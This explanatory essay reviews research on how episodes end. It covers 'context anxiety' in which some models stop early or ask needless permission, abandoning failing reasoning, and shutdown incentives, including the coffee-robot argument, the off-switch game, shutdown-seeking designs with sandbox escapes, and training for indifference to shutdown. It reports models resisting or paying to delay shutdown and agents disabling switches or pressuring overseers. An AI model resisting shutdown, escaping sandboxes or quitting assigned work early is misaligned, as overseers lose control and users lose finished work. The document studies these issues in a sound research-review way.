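*Beyond the Verdict* adds further conditions. Its revised penalty applies only to an attempt that earns a reward of at least 0.9 before the deduction and is long compared with the other best attempts at the same problem. At least a quarter of the attempts in the group must also have reached the top reward, so a rare success on a hard problem is not penalized, however long it is. Of two runs continued from the same point in training, the one with this penalty produced shorter responses and fewer timeouts,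 and its reward did not fall late in training, as the other run's did.

### Stopping for fear of running out of room

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On a long task, the window fills with instructions, files and tool results. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen that kept track of this limit. When the model estimated that it was near the end of the window, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Developers call this "context anxiety".

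The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. This error can make a model stop too early even if its rule for when to stop is sensible. Suppose a task needs 60,000 more tokens and 80,000 remain. The model should finish the task, but if it estimates that only 40,000 remain, wrapping up and handing over what it has will look like the better choice.

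Cognition's developers first put reminders to keep working at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. They then got better results by switching on a version of the model with a million-token window but capping actual use at 200,000 tokens, after which the model stopped rushing. Only the apparent working space had grown, so this is fairly good evidence that the model's estimate of its remaining space triggered the early finish. Cognition gives no before-and-after rates, however.

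The trick doesn't show how the model came to act this way. The model may have learned to finish before the limit because attempts that were cut off scored badly in training. Similarly, when Pardo and colleagues' one-legged robot had access to a clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. But no published training experiment on Sonnet 4.5 tests this explanation.

Anthropic saw the same behavior in its own harness, the program that runs a model, carries out its tool calls and manages its memory. Summarizing the earlier conversation to continue the same session was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the harness had to clear the context window completely and start a fresh agent with a note about the work so far. The behavior largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, and the engineer dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the stronger claim that the behavior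 was gone and the resets had become "dead weight".

Newer models still sometimes stop early. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have a built-in count of their remaining context, and Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. But Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that in very long sessions this later model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to hand off or trims its own work. This usually happens when the harness displays a countdown of remaining tokens. The guide recommends hiding the countdown or telling the model that it has plenty of context left.

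Fable 5 also occasionally ended a turn by announcing its next step without taking it, or by asking permission for something the user had already requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes both behaviors in the next version. It suggests an instruction that begins by telling the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions, and this opening sentence produces much of the effect. The instruction may also make the model less likely to ask when a request is ambiguous. In late 2026, Anthropic still lists finishing long tasks as a point that needs attention with Fable 5.2, and stopping early in long agent prompts as one for Haiku 5.5.

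These guides establish what the models do and which instructions help, but they don't trace the behavior to a reward. A model that stops to ask permission may have learned to do so from conversations in which a person was there to answer, where asking would often be right.

### Abandoning reasoning that is unlikely to succeed

When a model's reasoning has gone wrong beyond repair, continuing is wasteful and often leads to a wrong answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a rule for stopping partway. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abandoning the attempt earns a fixed fallback reward r between 0 and 1. The fallback reward represents the value of whatever happens next, such as passing the question to a person or a stronger model.

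At each token, the value of continuing is the probability that the finished answer will be correct, given the text so far. The model stops as soon as this value drops below a threshold r. If r is 0.3, the model keeps going while it has a 40% chance of success and stops when a mistake lowers the chance to 20%.

If the probabilities are exact, this rule never scores worse on average than always finishing, or than deciding from the question alone. It can still stop too soon. Suppose r is 0.5 and the model has a 45% chance of success, so the rule stops it. Suppose also that the next few lines would show whether the approach works, and are equally likely to raise the chance to 90% or lower it to 0. Reading those lines and quitting only if the chance falls to 0 scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average, compared with 0.5 for quitting now. Davidov and colleagues account for this in their proofs,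 where checking at a later fixed point can score higher if reasoning that looks hopeless tends to recover.

A small network estimated the probability. It was trained to predict, from the language model's internal activity at each token, whether the final answer would be right. The language model itself did not change, so it couldn't learn to quit everything, as some models did when abstaining was part of their training.

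They tested the rule on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the accuracy of the remaining answers when the program abandoned 90% of the attempts on competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy when finishing everything | New rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 91% | 75% |

On grade-school problems, where the models already got 87% and 88% right, abandoning 10% of attempts raised accuracy to 92%. On average, the rule stopped attempts in the first half of the text. At the 10% rate, it saved fewer tokens than methods that decide before any reasoning begins (63% to 86% as many), because it can decide only after the model has written some of its reasoning.

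Two studies of agents found similar benefits from stopping early. *EET* (2026) used records of earlier attempts to decide when coding agents should stop working on a software issue. It cut costs by 19% to 55% across three agents and lowered the share of issues resolved by at most 0.2%. It identified chances to stop early on only 11% of issues. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025), a weaker agent in a simulated physical environment left tasks it was failing and asked a stronger agent for help. Agents that could not leave early often continued without making progress until they reached the step limit.

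### How much the fallback should be worth

The high accuracy in the mathematics tests comes with fewer correct answers overall. Out of 100 competition problems, Phi-3 gets 16 right if it finishes them all. If it abandons 90, it gets about six of the other ten right, which means about 80 fewer wrong answers but also ten fewer correct ones. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abandoned problem r, Phi-3 averages 0.9r + 0.064 per problem when it abandons 90% of them and 0.16 when it finishes them all. Quitting that often therefore raises the score only if r is above about 0.11. For Qwen, which loses far more correct answers, r has to be above about 0.38.

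In Davidov and colleagues' results, a higher fallback makes the program abandon more attempts, and accuracy rises among the answers that remain. A lower fallback gives more answers, including more wrong ones. These results contradict their written claim that a lower fallback gives higher accuracy on the remaining answers.

Suppose a model faces equal numbers of three kinds of problem, which it solves 80%, 30% and 5% of the time, and passing a problem to someone else is actually worth 0.1. The table shows what happens if the designer sets the fallback at 0.1 or at a different value.

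| Fallback reward | Problems abandoned | Correct answers per 100 problems | Real value per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 38 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | Those with a 5% chance | 37 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | Those with a 5% or 30% chance | 27 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | All | 0 | 0.10 |

When giving up earns a reward of 0.1, the model gives up only on problems where someone else would do better, but at 0.9 it gives up on problems it would usually solve. This mistake doesn't show up in the score the model is maximizing, because giving up on every problem earns 0.9 per problem.

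The right fallback value depends on who takes over the task. If a stronger agent solves 60% of the tasks it receives, and 0.1 is subtracted for the resources it uses, the fallback should be 0.5. If nobody takes over, abandoning a task saves only the remaining computing time, and the fallback should be close to zero. A fixed value also doesn't reflect how much work is left. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting the fallback vary, since a nearly solved problem may be worth finishing even when the model is only moderately likely to get it right.

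## What these endings imply about AI systems seeking or resisting shutdown

The wolf that ran into a rock and the walker that only balanced did better by changing when their episodes ended. An AI system that could influence whether people switch it off might have a similar incentive. Researchers have used this reasoning to argue that advanced systems will resist shutdown, and to design systems that would seek it.

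### Death as a state with zero reward

Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied the question in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* using AIXI, an idealized mathematical model of a learning agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI, but mathematicians can prove things about its choices.

At each step, AIXI assigns probabilities to what it might observe next, and these can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3% chance of dying at that step. They prove that an agent maximizing its expected return acts exactly as if death were a state with zero reward forever, because both add nothing to the expected return.

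Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that already knows its environment. An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0. The agent therefore avoids death if all rewards are positive, because every way of staying alive is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, staying alive is always worth less than 0, so the agent takes the first fatal action available.

The sign of the rewards matters only because the reward for death stays at zero. Suppose an agent gets 0.6 points per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9:

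| Change to the rewards | Per step alive | Per step dead | Return from living | Return from death | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Live |
| Subtract 1 while alive | −0.4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | Die |
| Subtract 1 always | −0.4 | −1 | −4 | −10 | Live |

The rewards in the last row are all negative, but the agent still avoids death. Martin and colleagues make the same point about their theorems. The zero for death is like the zero most learning programs assign to a terminal state, and a designer could choose another number.

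"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" suggests that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, a safeguard that triggers when a system becomes too capable. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself further. The paper acknowledges that such an agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to self-destruct is a significant design problem.

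### Why most goals favor staying on

Most people who write about advanced AI expect the opposite incentive, to avoid being shut down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point, there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and disabling the switch loses 0.02 points. The robot earns 0.9 points on average if it leaves the switch alone and 0.98 if it disables it. Staying on helps the robot finish this task, as it would with almost any other, so it has a reason to disable the switch even without a fear of death or a reward for surviving.

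In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) defines the problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press. Such an agent will try to stop anyone pressing the button if it prefers what happens when it stays on, and will press the button itself if it prefers what happens after shutdown. Only an exact tie between the two outcomes removes both incentives, and a slight improvement to either outcome breaks the tie.

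The preprint of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that more patient agents will give up more to influence the shutdown button. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 point per step would give up 11 times as much to keep running as it would with a discount factor of 0.9.

These arguments take the agent's goal as given. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask which goals an agent is likely to have after training. They assume that training determines the agent's rewards only in situations it has encountered, and that all reward functions consistent with training are equally likely. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or continue.

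Suppose that shutting down gives 5 points once, while continuing leads to a state worth 2 points that the agent can revisit, for a discounted total of 4 points. Shutting down is better in this case. But if we swap the two rewards, continuing gives 10 points and shutting down gives 2. Each reward function that favors shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favors staying on. If the agent can revisit several states, there are several such counterparts, and shutdown becomes the less likely choice.

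This step of the proof works only if the rewards are positive, because repeated visits multiply losses as well as gains. It also counts the reward for shutdown only once. If that reward continued forever, like the reward for the absorbing state in imitation learning, swapping the rewards would not always reverse the choice.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all reward functions consistent with training are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. Similarly, a system that has learned to honor shutdown requests would probably honor new ones. Thorstad also points out that an agent may have several goals. A robot that values people's wishes as well as coffee could lose more than it gains by disabling its off switch.

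Thorstad argues against the claim that it is hard to build competent agents that would accept shutdown when they are about to cause an existential catastrophe. Even if that claim is false, milder resistance could be common, and Thorstad agrees that it is reasonable to worry about training that includes few shutdown requests. Some language models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests, though clearer instructions have greatly reduced or eliminated the behavior.

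### The off-switch game

A robot that is unsure what people want can have a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

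Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 points to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. The expected values are

- acting immediately: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a person who always decides correctly: 0.7 × 10 = 7.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person decides rationally, because such a person stops the action only when it would be harmful. Waiting is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad.

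The robot has less reason to wait if the person makes mistakes. If the person decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, so the robot should act immediately when e is above 30%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if the person errs less than 5% of the time. In this example, the robot should wait only if the person is right more often than its own best guess would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

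An unreliable person can also give the robot a reason to switch itself off. If the chance that the action is good is only 30%, acting is worth −4 and waiting is worth 3 − 10e, where e is the person's error rate. When the person errs more than 30% of the time, the robot's best choice is to shut down. It avoids a bad result by stopping, as a language model does when it abstains.

Thorstad uses similar reasoning against Thornley's theorem, which describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A shutdown request is evidence that continuing could be harmful, and it may change what the agent prefers. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something off the ground but drops it when told to. The reply depends on the agent giving weight to human wishes, because a robot rewarded only for coffee would gain nothing by treating the request as evidence.

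### Systems designed to seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. To make it useful, its designers would put obstacles in the way and remove them in exchange for completed tasks. They could lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes, so that the AI would have to work for access. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut down rather than use its new ability to harm people.

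Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could put a button in the training environment and give a large reward for pressing it. Shutdown also leaves less room for excess. An AI told to make at least a thousand paperclips could keep making more in case it had miscounted, but one that has shut down can't take further precautions.

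*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of shutting itself down quickly and with little effect on the world. Its secondary goal, if it can't do that, is to help people. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple shutdown button just outside it. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it.

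Any ability that would worry the designers should also give the AI an easy way out of the inner sandbox. If they worry about unrestricted web access, they can set up a web page that triggers shutdown as soon as the AI visits it. If they worry about manipulation, they can include puzzles that require an understanding of other minds but are easier than manipulating a real person.

Conitzer shows that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI under this scheme if four assumptions hold:

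- for every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox
- developers test a system with abilities between those two levels before they try a more powerful one
- that system immediately escapes and presses the button
- developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The second rules out a sudden jump in ability, and the fourth depends on people giving up a system they may have found useful. Developers could instead strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system. The scheme might still help when some assumptions fail, because the AI could happen to acquire an ability that opens the sandbox before it acquires one the designers overlooked.

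### Objections to shutdown-seeking systems

One objection is that such a system would waste its time trying to shut down. Conitzer replies that designers should be able to arrange the task so that the AI's best choice is to try briefly and then work. Suppose shutdown is worth 1,000 points, an hour of work is worth 1, and there is a 10% chance that the sandbox has a way out. If it does, each hour of searching has a 50% chance of finding it. The first hour of searching is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 points. Each failure lowers the probability that a way out exists, and after six failed hours another hour is worth only about 0.9 points, so the AI should start working.

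This works only if the AI can trade one goal against the other. If shutdown had absolute priority, even a tiny chance of achieving it would outweigh any amount of useful work, and the AI would never stop searching for a way to shut down.

The AI might also choose a harmful route to shutdown, such as destroying the building it runs in. A shutdown button that is easy to press makes this less likely, but the button also has to be reliable. If the button works 99% of the time and an explosion works 99.9% of the time, an AI that maximizes only its chance of shutting down should choose the explosion. Conitzer would therefore include speed and minimal side effects in the goal, though both are hard to specify precisely. Goldstein and Robinson argue that trying to shut down directly would be more reliable than seizing power first, because an AI that tried to seize power would risk being blocked.

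Training could also go wrong. An AI rewarded for pressing a shutdown button might learn to value pressing the button instead of shutting down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it without shutting down.

If the AI can't reach the button, it may put pressure on people to press it. The robot that bumped into furniture until its overseer stepped in had the same incentive. Goldstein and Robinson think the danger is less serious than critics have suggested, and note that people who see an AI trying to seize power can simply let it shut down. That would end the immediate danger, but the AI would have achieved its goal by making a threat. In Conitzer's design, an AI that can manipulate people should already have an easier way out, since it could presumably persuade someone to visit the web page. The designers would still have to correctly judge which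 abilities make manipulation possible.

The AI could also create other systems before shutting down, perhaps to make sure that it stays off. Those systems might not seek shutdown themselves. Conitzer's main defense is to make shutdown so quick and dependable that the AI has no reason to prepare for it. The definition of shutdown also matters. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI that considered itself identical with all its copies might try to destroy every one.

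An AI that works for years and then finds a way to shut down could harm people who have come to depend on it. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that a system either solves immediately or never solves, so that any shutdown happens early.

### Training for indifference to episode length

An agent that doesn't prefer a longer or shorter run has no reason to resist shutdown or seek it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer earning more money to earning less in a ten-step run, but it would have no preference between any ten-step run and any twenty-step run.

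Here "preference" refers only to behavior. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random. It can still have no preference after one of the options improves. In Thornley's example, a person might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No single scale of value can represent those choices, so this lack of preference doesn't require the options to be exactly tied in value, as it would for an ordinary agent.

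The training method gives an agent repeated attempts at the same task and a lower reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used it in small grids where agents collected coins and could step on a button that delayed shutdown. The reward for a coin of value c was

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a fixed number below 1, i is the number of the current attempt, and a is how many earlier attempts had the same length. There are k possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in an attempt of the length it chose.

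Suppose an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run but needs a long run to reach one worth 4. Each coin is the best available for its length, so c/m is 1 for both. With λ = 0.9 and 32 attempts, an agent that always takes the long run earns 15.9 in total, while one that chooses a length at random each time averages about 32.7. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, at 32.9, but the agent can't remember its earlier choices. Taking the smaller coin in a long run halves the reward, so the agent still has a reason to perform well within each length.

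*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* introduced the method with simple agents in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues tested it on 200 grids not seen in training. With each of two learning algorithms, the agents collected 74% of the value available for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for agents trained on coins alone. They also chose between lengths fairly evenly, scoring 0.75 and 0.77 on a measure where 1 is an even split between two lengths, while the agents trained on coins alone scored 0. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly helped their agents avoid overfitting to the training grids.

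Choosing at random between lengths is not the same as leaving a shutdown button alone. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, an agent trained this way also won't pay to change when it shuts down. The table shows such a choice:

| Choice | Score in a short run | Score in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
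| Pay 2 points to delay it | 8 | 18 | 90% | 17 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score will give up some points to delay shutdown if it can score more over a longer run. The agent Thornley describes ignores how likely a long run is and compares scores only between runs of the same length, so it doesn't try to change when it is shut down.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this prediction on two language models with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts about short and long runs, then gave them 500 prompts with choices like the one in the table.

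| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before | After | Prompts where this was the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

An earlier test with a smaller Llama model measured more directly how often models influenced a human overseer. Models trained with the new reward did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for models trained with an ordinary reward.

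The improvement is large, but a 30% chance of accepting a lower score to delay shutdown is far from the complete indifference Thornley describes. Further tests suggest that the Llama model had partly learned to avoid options that influence shutdown, because it avoided them even when they improved its score at every length. The Qwen model behaved more as the theory predicts. Both models chose between written options, so the tests don't show what they would do with real control over their shutdown.

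Thorstad objects that this training sacrifices performance. In the coin example, an agent that always delays shutdown collects 4 points, while one that chooses at random whether to delay averages 3. If the coin reached by delaying were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the total value collected. Thornley replies that, in an uncertain world, these agents would still plan and work effectively, much as a person might if they were certain that nothing could change the date of their death. But if accidental damage counts as shutdown, such an agent might also spend no effort on avoiding damage.

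The method doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create other agents. In a comment on the LessWrong post, one of its authors argues that exact copies would share the original's indifference, and that the original would not give anything up to hide what it was doing. An agent with different preferences would be harder to create, because it would probably need its own training.

### When steps toward shutdown earn reward

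A reward can also make it valuable for a system to stay on when the people who supplied the reward wanted it to shut down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this could happen when a reward gives credit for steps toward a goal as well as for the goal itself.

The main example has three states. In a version with specific numbers, an agent at the start has a 1% chance on each step of reaching an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point. It can then stay there or go on to a goal worth 100 points and return to the start. Repeating the full trip earns an average of 0.97 points per step. If a learned reward mistakenly gives the intermediate state 5 points, staying there appears to earn 5 points per step, while repeating the trip appears to earn about 1.03. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays in the intermediate state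 and actually loses 1 point per step, which is the worst possible result.

Human preferences can produce this mistake. A person may choose a clip because it seems likely to lead to a good outcome, but standard methods treat the choice as a judgment of the rewards within the clip. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed indefinitely at the top of a ladder it had to use to reach a key.

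Suppose people want a robot to return to its charger and shut down, but its learned reward gives 20 points for shutting down and 1 point for each step spent at the charger. At a discount factor of 0.99, standing there forever returns 100 points, so the robot maximizes its return by never shutting down. Marklund and colleagues raise the possibility that this mechanism could prevent shutdown, but only as a possibility. It could also affect systems designed to seek shutdown, if their training gave credit for getting close to the button. Potential-based shaping would avoid the problem.

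### From training episodes to deployed systems

The end of a training episode is different from the shutdown of a deployed system. When a simulated robot falls, the program uses the result to adjust the policy and starts another episode. Switching off a deployed system stops it from acting, perhaps permanently, although other copies may still be running. There may be no reward or further training at that point, so the value of zero assigned to terminal states in training need not affect what the system does.

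Habits learned in training can still affect what a system does later. The one-legged robot that learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out would presumably do the same after training if it saw the same clock, even without a reward. Whether a system would react similarly to a person about to switch it off depends on how its policy generalizes. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) therefore considers only what the trained policy does in deployment. It treats a system as accepting shutdown if the system eventually reaches a shutdown state, even if it could have avoided that state.

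A training program can also learn from thousands of falls, whereas AIXI can't learn from its own death. Suppose AIXI initially considers it equally likely that its environment is safe or carries a 10% risk of death per step. If it survives 20 steps, the probability it assigns to the dangerous environment drops to 11%, whatever the real risk. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the risk along the path it takes approaches zero. A deployed system that learned only from its own experience could similarly underestimate its risk of permanent shutdown.

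Trained systems may not pursue reward at all, even though reward shaped their behavior. The theorems describe agents that choose whatever has the highest return, but training only makes some behaviors more likely than others. Unlike a successful reward maximizer, Jueng's agents went to a pit when the goal had a higher return, and language models trained with a large penalty declined some questions when answering would have brought more reward.

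This is a problem both for proposals to build shutdown-seeking systems and for predictions of resistance. Conitzer notes that a language model's behavior depends on more than its prompt. If earlier training taught it to complete every goal it is given, it might delay shutdown until it had finished its secondary goal. Training could also produce a system that appears to have the right goal in every test but pursues a different one in other situations.

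But the argument that most goals favor staying on doesn't depend on a system pursuing reward. If training gives a system some other lasting goal and the ability to plan, shutdown could still prevent it from reaching that goal. The LessWrong experiment also shows that a language model can act on this incentive without being specially trained to. Before the new training, Qwen assigned a 62% probability to paying to delay shutdown when doing so raised the expected score described in the prompt.

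The small agents are therefore better evidence about the incentives a designer can create than about what an advanced system will want. Inferences from them to advanced systems are strongest when a system is trained on tasks it can end itself and later works on similar tasks, as coding agents do. They are much weaker when a system faces permanent shutdown for the first time, because we cannot infer its goals or how much it values being off from its training reward. Cullen and colleagues plan to test their method on agents that operate computers and websites, which could influence shutdown by taking actions instead of choosing from a list.
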